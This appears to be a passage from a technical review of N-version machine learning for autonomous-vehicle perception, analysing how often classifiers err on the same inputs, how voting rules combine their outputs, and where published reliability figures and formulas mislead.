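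The formula is probably too favourable to that design. It treats a second input that model 1 would get right as a typical easy input, although it shows the same scene that has just misled model 1 once. The MNIST counts allow a rough check. The first convolutional network misread 109 original digits, and it misread 93 of them again after Machida added noise, so β is 0.85. The larger convolutional network misread 46 of the original 109, so α is 0.42 with the first network as model 1. Per 10,000 digits, the designs compare as follows:

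- One network, original and noisy image: 93 coincident errors, measured
- Two networks, original image only: 46 coincident errors, measured
- Two networks, one image each: about 39 coincident errors, predicted by the formula

The prediction assumes that noise leaves the second network's accuracy unchanged. It also includes less than 0.1 of a coincident error from the 16 digits that the first network misread originally but read correctly with noise. If those digits are badly written, the second network may misread several of them, which would erase much of the predicted gain over 46.

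Machida's 2025 talk avoids the assumption by using separate probabilities for model 2, depending on whether the second input would have misled model 1, and engineers then have to measure both. The talk also compares all six ways of assigning two networks, LeNet and AlexNet, to original and noisy MNIST images. The probability of avoiding a wrong output ranged from 0.9916 to 0.9967, so the worst design gave about two and a half times as many wrong outputs as the best.

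Single errors matter as well as coincident ones, because when exactly one output is wrong, the two outputs disagree and a system that requires agreement gives no answer. This happens on 51 digits for the original and noisy images, 106 for the two networks, and 648 for the original and rotated images, even though the last pair has only 76 coincident errors.

### What the overlap measures hide

Researchers measure the overlap between two error sets in several ways, and the same data can look quite different under each measure. The counts below come from Machida's MNIST experiments, and the other columns are calculated from them. "Network" refers to the first convolutional network.

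| Pair | Separate errors | Coincident errors | Share of smaller set | Share of larger set | Correlation | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and larger network | 109, 89 | 46 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Network and random forest | 109, 293 | 82 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Network on original and noisy images | 109, 128 | 93 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The conditional probability P(model 2 wrong | model 1 wrong) is easy to interpret, but it depends on which model comes first. The forest is wrong on 75 per cent of the network's errors, while the network is wrong on only 28 per cent of the forest's. Dividing the number of shared errors by the size of the smaller error set always gives the higher figure. By that measure, the forest is a worse partner for the network than the larger network is. Dividing by the larger set makes the forest seem better, but only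 because the forest makes so many additional errors of its own.

The correlation between two models' errors corrects for the overlap expected by chance. It is (P₁₂ − f₁f₂) / √[f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)], where f₁ and f₂ are the models' error rates and P₁₂ is the probability that both are wrong. It is zero if the errors are independent, and it can reach 1 only if the error rates are equal. Error consistency makes a similar correction to c, the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. It is (c − c₀)/(1 − c₀), where c₀ = (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) + f₁f₂ is the value of c expected under independence.

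Neither chance-corrected measure shows how often the system will fail. Two independent models that are each wrong 40 per cent of the time score zero on each measure, but both are wrong on 16 per cent of inputs. By either measure, pairing with the forest looks at least as good as pairing with the larger network, although it leaves 82 coincident errors instead of 46. None of the measures shows whether two wrong models gave the same wrong label, which matters for voting, or whether the misread sign was a stop sign or a parking notice. For object detection, the evaluator must also decide when a misplaced box counts as an error. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes two measures, Cov_OD and Cer_OD, for such systems.

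The symbol α stands for different measures in different sources. Machida's first paper divides by the size of the smaller error set, Wen and colleagues divide by the size of the larger, and the 2025 talk uses a conditional probability. The formula in Machida's MNIST paper divides by the total number of test images, but the paper's values, such as 0.7523 for the network and the forest, are shares of the smaller error set.

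All these figures describe a labelled test set. Machida points out in *Using Diversities to Model the Reliability of N-version Machine Learning System* that nobody can obtain a model's full error set or the true distribution of its inputs. A car's inputs on the road also have no labels. Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020), in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, partly address this with a test for three binary classifiers that needs no labels. They count how often each combination of outputs occurs, then solve for the true share of each label as if the errors were independent. That share must be a ratio of whole numbers, so if the solution contains a square root that doesn't simplify, the errors were almost certainly dependent. They concede that the test has limited practical use, since real classifiers nearly always have some dependence and the test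 doesn't measure how much.

### The traffic-sign figures

Wen and colleagues estimated the α in their reliability models using the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. They trained three networks on the same images, with the same seed and number of passes through the data, so architecture was the main deliberate difference. On 12,630 test images, AlexNet made 504 errors (96.0 per cent accuracy), LeNet made 881 (93.0 per cent) and ResNet50 made 998 (92.1 per cent). For each pair of networks, they divided the number of coincident errors by the larger of the two error counts, then averaged the three results to get α = 0.37.

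The networks' errors overlap more than an average α of 0.37 suggests, because the highest possible average is about 0.65. Even if ResNet50 misread every sign that AlexNet misread, their α would be only 504/998, or 0.51. The corresponding limits are 0.57 for AlexNet and LeNet, and 0.88 for LeNet and ResNet50. Independent errors would give an average of about 0.05, so the measured average is more than seven times that value and slightly over halfway from independence to complete containment.

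Individual pairs may overlap more or less than the average. If every pair had an α of exactly 0.37, AlexNet, the most accurate of these networks, would share about 369 errors with ResNet50. That would be 37 per cent of ResNet50's errors but 73 per cent of AlexNet's, so ResNet50 would usually be wrong when AlexNet was.

The choice of denominator also affects the reliability calculation. For two healthy versions, Wen and colleagues multiply α by the average error rate of the three networks, 6.3 per cent, and get a failure probability of 2.3 per cent, or about 294 of the test images. But α is a share of the larger error set, so it should be multiplied by the larger error rate. An average α of 0.37 then implies between 347 and 369 coincident errors for an average pair, depending on how the overlap divides among the pairs. If the errors were independent, there would be about 48. The published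 calculation therefore understates the coincident errors by 15 to 20 per cent.

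## How voting turns separate outputs into one

The traffic-sign networks often misread the same images. When two versions err on the same image, the voter determines whether the error reaches the planner. It may pass on the wrong label, choose the right one from a third version, or withhold an output.

### Rules for choosing a label

The simplest rules count labels. In two-of-two voting, the system outputs a label only if both versions give it. Two-of-three voting requires two matching labels from three versions, and unanimity requires all three. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025), which compares ways to make classifiers withhold doubtful outputs, calls the general rule k-out-of-n voting, where k of the n versions must agree. Raising k lets fewer wrong labels through but also withholds more correct ones.

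Other voting rules give some versions more influence than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) compares several of them. In weighted voting, each version has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the label with the largest total weight wins. With three versions, if one has a weight above 1/2, the system always outputs that version's label. If every weight is below 1/2, any two versions that agree outvote the third, as in two-of-three voting, and the weights matter only when all three labels differ.

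Soft voting adds up the scores, between 0 and 1, that each version gives every possible label, instead of counting only each version's top label. Suppose three versions classify a faded stop sign. Two score "yield" slightly above "stop", at 0.55 to 0.45 and 0.52 to 0.48, while the third gives "stop" 0.98. Counting labels would produce "yield" by two votes to one, but soft voting produces "stop", with a total of 1.91 to 1.09. However, networks can be wrong with high confidence, so one overconfident version can outweigh two correct ones. Weighted soft voting multiplies each version's scores by that version's weight before adding them.

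A two-of-three voter doesn't need the third label when the first two agree, because the third can't change the result. Afrin and Machida used this to save time in a system with a slow transformer and two faster networks. Running the transformer only when the other two disagreed gave the same results as running all three every time, and on one image set it cut the average response time from 19.2 to 11.3 milliseconds. A car that must meet a deadline for every image still has to allow time for the transformer to run.

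### How shared errors limit a two-of-three vote

If three versions are each wrong with probability p and fail independently, two or more are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. Ege and colleagues extended this to shared errors, and Wen and colleagues adopt their formula. Let α be the probability that one version is wrong on an input given that another is wrong on it, and assume α is the same for every pair.

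- All three are wrong with probability p × α × α = α²p.
- A particular pair is wrong and the remaining version is right with probability p × α × (1 − α). There are three such pairs, so exactly two versions are wrong with probability 3αp(1 − α).

The failure probability of the system is therefore

F = 3αp(1 − α) + α²p = αp(3 − 2α).

If α = p, an error in one version does not change the probability of an error in another, and the formula becomes the one for independent failures. Voting beats a single version when F < p, which means α(3 − 2α) < 1, or (1 − α)(1 − 2α) > 0. When α is below 1, this holds only if α < 1/2. Between 1/2 and 1, the voting system is more likely to fail than a single version, by up to 12.5 per cent at α = 0.75.

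Eckhardt and Lee's notion of difficulty helps explain the threshold. Suppose no version fails on an easy input, and every version fails on a hard one with probability α. An error then means the input is hard, so another version is also wrong with probability α. Calculating the majority's failures on hard inputs gives the formula above. When α exceeds 1/2, most versions get a typical hard input wrong, so a majority vote fails more often than a single version.

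The formula assumes that, when one version is wrong, the other two err independently of each other. This can make voting look less effective than it is. If half of each version's errors fall on inputs that all three get wrong, and the other half fall on inputs that the other two get right, then α is 1/2 and the formula predicts no benefit. In fact, voting removes every unshared error and halves the failure rate. To predict the effect of voting, an engineer has to count the inputs that all three versions get wrong, as well as the overlap between pairs.

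For the traffic-sign networks, p was 0.063 and α was 0.37, although this α only approximates the conditional probability. The formula gives F = 0.053, compared with 0.011 under independence. On the 12,630 test images, these rates correspond to about 794 errors for an average network, 664 for the voting system and 144 for a voting system with independent failures. Voting therefore achieves a fifth of the reduction in errors that it would if the networks failed independently.

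AlexNet alone made only 504 errors, so a vote that improves on the average network may still do worse than the best one. The formula Wen and Machida derived for versions with unequal error rates also shows that three versions can be less reliable than one when their errors overlap heavily. If each pair of the traffic-sign networks had an α of exactly 0.37, the formula would give about 587 errors, more than AlexNet made. The actual number could be anywhere from 412 to 682, depending on how many images all three networks misread, so the vote might make fewer or more errors than AlexNet. The same uncertainty affects any measure that starts from the average version, including the one Nogueira and colleagues used for programs written by language models.

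Wen and colleagues publish a reliability of 0.9886 for three healthy networks, instead of 0.947, because a later version of the formula in their paper mistakenly multiplies the first term by p twice. By coincidence, the result is almost exactly the value for independent failures.

### Silence and the two meanings of reliability

A voter that can withhold an output has three possible results: correct, wrong and silent. "Reliability" can then mean the probability of not giving a wrong output, or the probability of giving a correct one. For a single classifier that always answers, the two are the same. For a voting system they can rank designs in opposite orders, as the traffic-sign values of p and α show:

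| System | Correct | Wrong | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Two versions, both must agree | 89.7% | 2.3% | 7.9% |
| Three versions, two must agree | 94.7% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Three versions, all must agree | 87.3% | 0.9% | 11.9% |

These figures depend on the formula's assumptions, and they count the wrong labels as matching whenever enough versions are wrong to win the vote. In practice, some of those labels will differ, so the voter will sometimes give no output instead of a wrong one.

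Wen and colleagues count a two-version system as successful when it gives no output. Its failure probability is αp, whereas the three-version system's is αp(3 − 2α), which is larger for any α below 1. Adding a third version therefore makes the system less reliable by this definition, however good the versions are, because it increases the number of pairs that can be wrong together from one to three. Wen and Machida likewise attribute the high scores of two-version systems to the decision rule. Under the other definition, the three-version system is more reliable, because the two-version system labels fewer images correctly than a single network does.

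Khokhar and colleagues propose two measures to show the effect of withholding outputs: the share of a classifier's errors that the system withholds, and the share of its withheld outputs that were errors. With two equally accurate versions and an α of 0.37, the voter withholds 63 per cent of the first version's errors. But the first version is right in half of the disagreements, so the voter discards one correct label for every wrong one it blocks.

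The value of that trade depends on what the vehicle can do without an output. Khokhar and colleagues argue that a car can usually tolerate missing a traffic sign in an occasional image, provided it recognises the sign early enough to brake or steer. For a pedestrian detector, they still prefer no output to a wrong one, since a missing output would probably trigger emergency braking. Railway systems already treat repeated missing outputs from a component as a malfunction and move to a safe state. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its designers need another way to handle a missing output.

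Waiting for the next image is the simplest response to a disagreement, but disagreements are unlikely to occur at random. A stop sign half under snow looks much the same a tenth of a second later, so two networks that disagree about it will probably go on disagreeing as the car approaches the junction. If disagreements did occur at random, in 7.9 per cent of images, a two-version system would give no output three times in a row only about once in 2,000 attempts. Wen and colleagues accept that their two-version result does not hold when skipping an output is unsafe. Gao and colleagues count a missing output as a traffic-sign failure, because the car may then drive past a sign it needed to obey.

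Khokhar and colleagues also tested voting on pictures of flowers, faces and food, altering about a fifth of the test images. Each of the three voting members could abstain. One was a DenseNet network that withheld its output if a separate check flagged the input as suspicious. On average it was right on 78.7 per cent of images, wrong on 18.1 per cent and gave no output for the rest. Another, an InceptionV3 network that withheld labels with a score below 0.8, was right on 65.6 per cent and wrong on 6.5 per cent. Voting among the three produced fewer wrong outputs than any other design compared, but it withheld many labels. The baseline was one chosen network, DenseNet, so the experiment doesn't establish whether voting beats the best of its members.

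### Boxes, missed objects and steering angles

Before a voter can count votes for a detected object, it has to match the detectors' boxes. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A voter might accept a match when this ratio is at least 0.5.

If two detectors draw same-sized boxes 40 pixels wide around a nearby pedestrian, and the boxes are 10 pixels apart horizontally, the ratio is 0.6 and the boxes match. For a distant pedestrian whose box is 20 pixels wide, the same 10-pixel offset gives a ratio of 0.33, and the voter treats the boxes as two objects, each seen by only one detector. In a crowd, the voter can make the opposite error and merge the boxes of two people standing close together.

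Missed objects cause a different problem. A detector that misses a pedestrian draws no box there, so when only one of three detectors draws a box, the voter can't tell a false alarm from a pedestrian the other two missed. Two-of-three voting deletes the box. If detectors missed pedestrians with the p and α of the traffic-sign networks, the system would miss 5.3 per cent of them. Keeping every box would reduce this to 0.9 per cent. But if false alarms overlapped to the same degree, the system would produce roughly twice as many of them as a single detector, and the car might brake for each one. The best voting rule for a pedestrian may therefore differ from the best rule for a parked car beside the lane.

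Steering angles are continuous, so two versions will hardly ever agree exactly. The voter needs a tolerance, but then two angles can each agree with a third without agreeing with each other. With a tolerance of 5 degrees, an angle of 4 degrees agrees with both 0 and 8 degrees, although those two are 8 degrees apart.

In *Model Fusion*, a short 2018 paper, Wu, Rubaiyat and colleagues tried one solution on three networks from an open competition to predict steering angles from road images. Their voter averages the networks' angles, weighting each in inverse proportion to the network's past error. Before averaging, it compares the three angles in pairs. If two agree and the third is too far from both, it drops the third network. If no two agree, it reports a double error. The tolerance for agreement comes from each network's largest deviation on earlier data, so a single very inaccurate prediction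 there could make the tolerance very wide.

Wu and colleagues added simulated rain, fog and snow to the images and changed their contrast and brightness. One network, Chauffeur, did badly in snow and another, Rambo, did badly in fog. Voting can benefit when networks fail in different conditions like this. Across the altered images, the combined system's root-mean-square error (a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight) was 40 per cent below the average for the three networks. Comparing it with Autumn, the network that performed well in all conditions, is a fairer test. Wu and colleagues report that the combination beat Autumn too, but the 40 per cent figure is not the margin over Autumn. They describe the results as preliminary.

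### Experiments with image classifiers

Wen and colleagues support the claim that N-version learning improves reliability by citing the steering experiment, NV-DNN (2019) and PolygraphMR (Latifi and colleagues, 2020). They give PolygraphMR as an example of unanimous voting. A later study by Wen and Machida (2023) related the reliability of a three-version traffic-sign classifier to the diversity of its models. Reports of more recent experiments include enough figures for a comparison with both the best and the average model.

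In a 2024 experiment, Afrin and Machida combined a vision transformer, ViT, with two other networks, BiT and ResNet. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and tested each system on 10,000 images. On CIFAR-100, they report a reliability of 93.36 per cent for two-of-three voting, compared with 91.75 per cent for ViT, the best single network. The voting system withheld 3.87 per cent of its outputs.

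They define reliability as the share of all inputs that the system labels correctly, but the published figures must leave out the withheld images. In one of their four-version systems, a reliability of 95.49 per cent and a withheld share of 10.99 per cent add up to more than 100. Counting all 10,000 CIFAR-100 images gives a different picture:

| System | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
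| Average of ViT, BiT and ResNet | 8,757 | 1,243 | 0 |
| ViT alone | 9,175 | 825 | 0 |
| Three versions, two must agree | 8,975 | 638 | 387 |
| Four versions, three must agree | 8,500 | 401 | 1,099 |

Three-version voting gives more correct labels than the average model and about half as many wrong ones. It gives 187 fewer wrong labels than ViT alone, but also 200 fewer correct ones. The four-version system adds a DenseNet and requires three matching labels, so its lower error count comes partly from a stricter rule. On CIFAR-10, where ViT is right on 98.69 per cent of images, three-version voting gave about as many wrong labels as ViT alone (133 and 131) and withheld a label on another 30 images. ViT was so much more accurate than the other two models there that voting had few errors to correct.

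Gao and colleagues returned to the German traffic signs in 2025 with AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They split the test images into two halves, using one to set the weights and the other, of 6,315 images, to compare the rules. They also rated the danger of each possible confusion. Mistaking a 30 km/h limit for an 80 km/h limit counts as severe, for example, whereas confusing a pedestrian crossing with a school crossing counts as harmless. A network's weight is inversely proportional to its risk score, in which a severe error counts ten times as much as a minor one. They also asked GPT-4o, a language model, to propose weights. Converting their percentages into images gives:

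| System | Wrong labels | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three networks | 217 | 27 |
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 118 | 17 |
| Two of three, AlexNet breaks ties | 134 | 17 |
| Two of three, EfficientNetB0 breaks ties | 111 | 15 |
| Soft voting | 106 | 14 |
| Weighted soft voting, risk-based weights | 101 | 11 |
| Weighted soft voting, GPT-4o's weights | 95 | 13 |

All the voting systems easily beat the average network. Whether two-of-three voting beats the best network depends on which label it uses when all three differ. Gao and colleagues' majority voter used the label from AlexNet, the least accurate network, and the voter made 16 more errors than EfficientNetB0. GPT-4o's weights of 0.206, 0.375 and 0.419 give no network more than half the total, so weighted voting with them is equivalent to two-of-three voting that uses EfficientNetB0's label when all three differ. This switch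 from AlexNet to EfficientNetB0 was enough to remove 23 errors.

With the risk-based weights, by contrast, EfficientNetB0 received 0.573, more than half the total, so weighted voting on labels should reproduce its output. In the second random split of the images, the voting results are identical to EfficientNetB0's. In the first, the published accuracy differs by exactly one percentage point, which suggests a misprint.

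Soft voting lets the weaker networks contribute without dominating the result. With risk-based weights, it made 17 fewer errors than EfficientNetB0 in the first split and 12 fewer in the second. On another set of traffic signs, ArTS, it reached 99.65 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.56 per cent for the best network and 99.57 per cent for plain majority voting. These gains are measured against the best model, but they are small, and the two German splits draw on the same pool of images. Severe errors fell from 17 to 11 in the first split but only from 16 to 14 in the second, so that improvement is even less certain. Gao and colleagues also tested the voting rules on deliberately altered images and found larger differences between the rules.

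## How often neural networks err on the same inputs

A two-of-three vote beats the best of its three models only if that model errs alone more often than the other two err together without it, a condition Machida derived in 2019. This is because the vote corrects the best model's error when the other two are right, but loses its correct answer when the other two are wrong. Machida counted the test images that all models in each group misread and those that all of them read correctly, and both numbers can be calculated from these counts. Here a vote counts as wrong whenever at least two models are wrong, even if their labels differ.

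| Models and test images | Best model's errors | Errors the vote corrects | Errors the vote adds | Vote's errors | Average model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, random forest, support vector machine; 10,000 digits | 109 | 20 | 104 | 193 | 233 |
| Three networks; 10,000 digits | 89 | 26 | 27 | 90 | 118 |
| Convolutional network, random forest, support vector machine; 2,520 Belgian traffic signs | 130 | 9 | 109 | 230 | 266 |

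Using three quite different algorithms did not help, because two of them were weak and often wrong together. On the traffic signs, the forest misread 114 of the 130 signs that the network misread; if their errors had been independent, it would have misread about 19. The forest and the support vector machine also both misread 109 signs that the network read correctly. The three networks on digits were closer in accuracy, and their vote was about as good as the best of them. Machida argues that a vote that comes close to the best model still has some value when an engineer doesn't know which model will be best in a new environment.

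He is more hopeful about using several models to detect errors than to correct them. On the traffic signs, all three models were wrong on only 86 images, so a voter that required all three to agree would have let through at most 86 wrong labels, instead of the network's 130. It would also have withheld at least 395 labels, nearly a sixth of the total.

### Sixty-six models on ImageNet

Machida used small models and small images. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet and several ResNets, DenseNets and Inception networks. They were studying the reuse of test sets rather than redundancy, and wanted to explain why researchers had tuned models against the same test images for years without visibly overfitting to them. They proposed that the models' mistakes were too similar for the repeated testing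 to cause much overfitting.

The models were right on 75.6 per cent of images on average. In an average pair, both models were right or both were wrong on 85 per cent of images, compared with 62 per cent if their errors had been independent. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and η is this rate of agreement, the probability that both are wrong is (p₁ + p₂ + η − 1)/2. For the average pair, this is about 17 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if errors were independent. When one model is wrong, the other is also wrong about 69 per cent of the time.

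With an overlap of 0.69, the formula that Wen and colleagues use for two-of-three voting predicts that the vote will be wrong on 27 per cent of images, more than the average single model. But it assumes that every image is either easy for all models or equally hard for all of them. Mania and colleagues make the same assumption in part of their analysis and concede that it isn't exact. If it were, all 66 models in their counts would be right on about 65 per cent of images and would practically never all miss the same one. In fact, they were all right on 27.8 per cent and all wrong on 4.7 per cent.

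Difficulty therefore varies much more from image to image than the formula allows, and a third model is more likely to share an error that two others make. This makes voting less harmful than the formula predicts. A vote among three average models performs as well as a single model if all three are wrong on about 13 per cent of images, compared with 12 per cent under the formula. No vote among the 66 models could have corrected the 4.7 per cent of images that they all missed, although some of those images may be mislabelled.

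### Which differences reduce the overlap

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk looked for the differences in training that make networks err on different images in *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021). They collected 82 models and compared them with one ResNet-50 that was right on 76.5 per cent of ImageNet's test images. Their main comparison used only models with accuracy between 74 and 78 per cent, so that differences in error overlap would not merely reflect differences in accuracy. They published the share of images that exactly one model of each pair got right. The "both wrong" figures below are calculated from that share with the formula above.

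| Second model | Main difference from ResNet-50 | Only one right | Both wrong | Share of ResNet-50's errors it also makes | Accuracy of the pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained again | Random seed | 8.5% | 19.4% | 83% | 77.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 11.4% | 17.6% | 75% | 78.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture (a transformer) | 14.7% | 17.1% | 73% | 78.9% |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 12.8% | 17.6% | 75% | 78.4% |
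| CLIP-S | Training data and objective | 16.9% | 15.5% | 66% | 80.4% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Training data and objective, no ImageNet labels | 23.0% | 12.5% | 53% | 83.4% |

SimCLR first learns from ImageNet pictures without their labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture. CLIP and ALIGN learn from pictures and captions collected from the web. A zero-shot model classifies an image by comparing it with the class names, without training on labelled examples of those classes. The combined accuracy in the last column comes from averaging the two models' scores, so the more confident model usually determines the prediction.

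Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues conclude that models make "increasingly uncorrelated errors" as their training differs more. Even with the largest differences in training, the errors are still far from independent. ALIGN errs on 53 per cent of the inputs that ResNet-50 gets wrong, while a model with ALIGN's accuracy and independent errors would err on 24.5 per cent of them.

The middle of the scale is also less orderly than the paper's ranking from seeds through settings, architectures and objectives to datasets. The 17 other architectures each made between 70 and 79 per cent of ResNet-50's errors. Only two models represented a change of objective, and both disagreed with ResNet-50 about as often as models with a different architecture did, as did a transformer trained on a larger version of ImageNet. The overlap fell substantially only for models trained on separately collected web data, and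 those models also had a different objective. The experiment can't show which change mattered more, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note that the most dissimilar models tend to combine both.

Training on separate data also changed which kinds of images a model handled well. CLIP-S did better than ResNet-50 on human-made objects and worse on natural ones, while changing the architecture produced no such pattern. Differences by class are more useful to perception engineers than scattered disagreement, because engineers can test whether the pattern recurs and decide which model to trust for which object.

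ALIGN's errors may be distinctive partly because of labelling conventions. ImageNet has a thousand narrow classes, and a model that has never seen how its annotators applied them will sometimes choose a defensible label that is officially wrong. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also tested ALIGN with a final layer fitted to ImageNet's labels, which allows a rough check. Zero-shot ALIGN is wrong on 24.5 per cent of images, made up of 12.5 per cent that ResNet-50 also gets wrong and 12.0 per cent that ResNet-50 gets right. After fitting, ALIGN is wrong on 15.3 per cent, and the corresponding figures are 11.0 and 4.3 per cent. Fitting removed almost two thirds of the errors that ResNet-50 did not make, but only an eighth of the shared ones.

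Car makers would normally train every version on the same labelled driving data. If the ALIGN result carries over, this will make each version more accurate but also make the versions' remaining errors more alike.

### Whether better models make more similar errors

As two models become more accurate, their coincident errors can become fewer but make up a larger share of all their errors. Suppose each model is wrong on 20 per cent of inputs and shares half of its errors with the other. Both are then wrong on 10 per cent of inputs. If each improves to a 5 per cent error rate but shares four fifths of its errors, both are wrong on only 4 per cent of inputs. However, each model is now right on one fifth of the inputs the other gets wrong, down from half.

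Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with seven more accurate models, with accuracies from 81 to 90 per cent. ResNet-50 and the weakest of the seven, EfficientNet-B3, were both wrong on 15.6 per cent of images. With the strongest, MPL, the figure fell to 7.9 per cent. But in all seven pairs, ResNet-50 was also wrong on 72 to 82 per cent of the images that the better model missed. These results are only weak evidence of how much two strong models' errors would overlap, because every pair included ResNet-50.

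Mania and colleagues compared 20 strong models of one family, whose designs came from an automated search on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The models were right on 96.8 per cent of images on average, and the average pair was both right or both wrong on 97.5 per cent. Both models in a pair were therefore wrong on about 2 per cent of images, compared with 0.1 per cent if errors were independent. When one was wrong, the other was also wrong about 60 per cent of the time, somewhat less often than for the ImageNet models. But joint errors were 19 times as common as they would be under independence, compared with three times for the ImageNet models, because independent errors would almost never coincide at such low error rates. Multiplying error rates would therefore underestimate joint errors by a larger factor for these more accurate models.

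Two papers from 2025 examined this question for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim and colleagues, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was substantially higher for pairs of accurate models, and for models that shared a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel and colleagues, used a measure that also accounts for correct answers and the probabilities a model assigns to each option. Its models ranged from 135 million to 72 billion parameters. Ghanem summarises its result as errors becoming more correlated as capability rises.

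These results carry over to vision only in part. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which doesn't show how often both are wrong. The measure is still relevant to a voter, because two matching wrong labels win a two-of-three vote. Kim and colleagues also caution that some wrong answers are closer to the right one than others, so accurate models may have good reason to choose them. With traffic signs, for instance, mistaking an 80 km/h limit for a 60 km/h limit is a more natural error than mistaking it for a stop sign.

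A common cause is plausible, since many vision backbones now learn from web images much as language models learn from web text. But neither study tested image classifiers, and the ImageNet figures don't show the proportion of shared errors rising steadily with accuracy.

For the image experiment in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained simple classifiers on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and tested them on 500. Errors were strongly correlated between two convolutional networks, and between a random forest and XGBoost, which are both built from decision trees. The convolutional networks' errors were only weakly correlated with those of the other methods. Li and colleagues did not optimise accuracy, because they wanted to save computing time and produce more varied errors, so some of the low correlations may only reflect the extra errors of weak models.

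They found more widespread error correlations among eight language models that they had fine-tuned to classify financial news. They attribute this to the models' shared transformer architecture. However, the language models had also undergone large-scale pretraining, unlike the small image classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show that errors on text are inherently more alike than errors on images.

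### Shared backbones and object detectors

Most practical perception models start from a pretrained backbone, so some of the overlap in their errors may come from sharing one. To study this, Li and colleagues added one trainable layer to each of several well-known backbones and fitted each resulting model separately to photographs, satellite images, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. A backbone that did well on one dataset tended to do well on the others. For example, both VGG backbones had lower error rates than both ResNets on all four.

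This shows that a poor backbone harms everything built on it. It doesn't measure coincident errors, because a model for digits and a model for clothing never classify the same picture. To measure them, a car maker would need to build two sign classifiers on one backbone and two on separate backbones, then compare how often the two classifiers in each pair misread the same signs. On ImageNet, two ResNet-50s that share only their design, data and training procedure have 83 per cent of their errors in common. Two classifiers that also share frozen weights would presumably have at least as many in common.

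Another experiment by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues supports this. They pooled the internal features of ResNet-50 and a second network, kept the most varied ones, and counted how many a simple classifier needed to reach 76 per cent accuracy. It needed 2,304 when the second network was a retrained ResNet-50, 1,392 when it had a different architecture, and 512 when it was trained on different data. Retrained copies seem to extract largely the same information from an image, and neither can use information that both fail to capture.

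The evidence for object detectors is more indirect. ImageNet classifiers choose one label for a picture, whereas a detector must also locate each object and can report objects that aren't there. Two detectors might share most of their missed pedestrians but few of their false alarms, and a single overlap figure would not show this difference. Machida used two summary measures for classifiers, coverage (the share of inputs that at least one model gets right) and certainty (the share that all of them get right). The detection measures proposed in 2026, Cov_OD and Cer_OD, have similar names.

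An object's distance from the camera is likely to affect how often detectors make the same errors more than any factor in the ImageNet studies. When a pedestrian fills only 20 pixels of an image, every model that uses the camera has very little detail to process, and a different architecture can't supply what is missing.

The three YOLOv5 detectors in Machida's driving experiments differed mainly in size. The closest comparison on ImageNet is between ResNet-50 and a ResNet with about twice as many layers and half the width. The deeper network misclassified 84 per cent of the images that ResNet-50 got wrong, slightly more than the retrained copy did. If detectors behave similarly, changing only a model's size is among the least effective ways to make a second version.

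### One better model instead

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, raise a more basic objection to running several networks. They compared deep ensembles, whose networks usually differ only in random seed, with single larger networks of similar accuracy, and found that the larger networks gave much the same benefits, including on data unlike the training data. They argue that an ensemble performs better on unfamiliar data because it is more accurate on ordinary data, and that one larger network can provide the same gain in accuracy.

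The ImageNet results fit the objection when the versions share their training data. Among pairs of ResNet-50 and another network trained only on ImageNet, with individual accuracies of 74 to 78 per cent, the best reached 79.7 per cent, less than the 80.9 per cent EfficientNet-B3 reached alone. Adding a weaker version can even reduce accuracy. ViT-G/14, a very large transformer, fell from 88.9 to 88.4 per cent when Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues averaged its scores with ResNet-50's. ResNet-50 was right where ViT-G/14 was wrong on fewer than 3 per cent of images, and wrong where ViT-G/14 was right on 15 per cent, so averaging could introduce more errors than it could fix.

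In a follow-up, *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), Abe and colleagues found that encouraging disagreement during training helped ensembles of small networks but tended to harm ensembles of large, accurate ones. This is partly because two networks that both label an image correctly can disagree only if one of them becomes wrong, and accurate networks are both right on most images.

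Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found a milder form of the same effect when they varied dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. With dropout at 0.7, a second ResNet-50 disagreed with the first more often, and exactly one of them was right on 10.6 per cent of images instead of 8.5. But the proportion that both got wrong fell only from 19.4 to 19.2 per cent. Nearly all the new disagreement came from additional errors, and the pair's combined accuracy fell from 77.3 to 76.9 per cent. They also cite earlier work in which ensembles of networks trained on subsets of the data did no better than one network trained on all of it.

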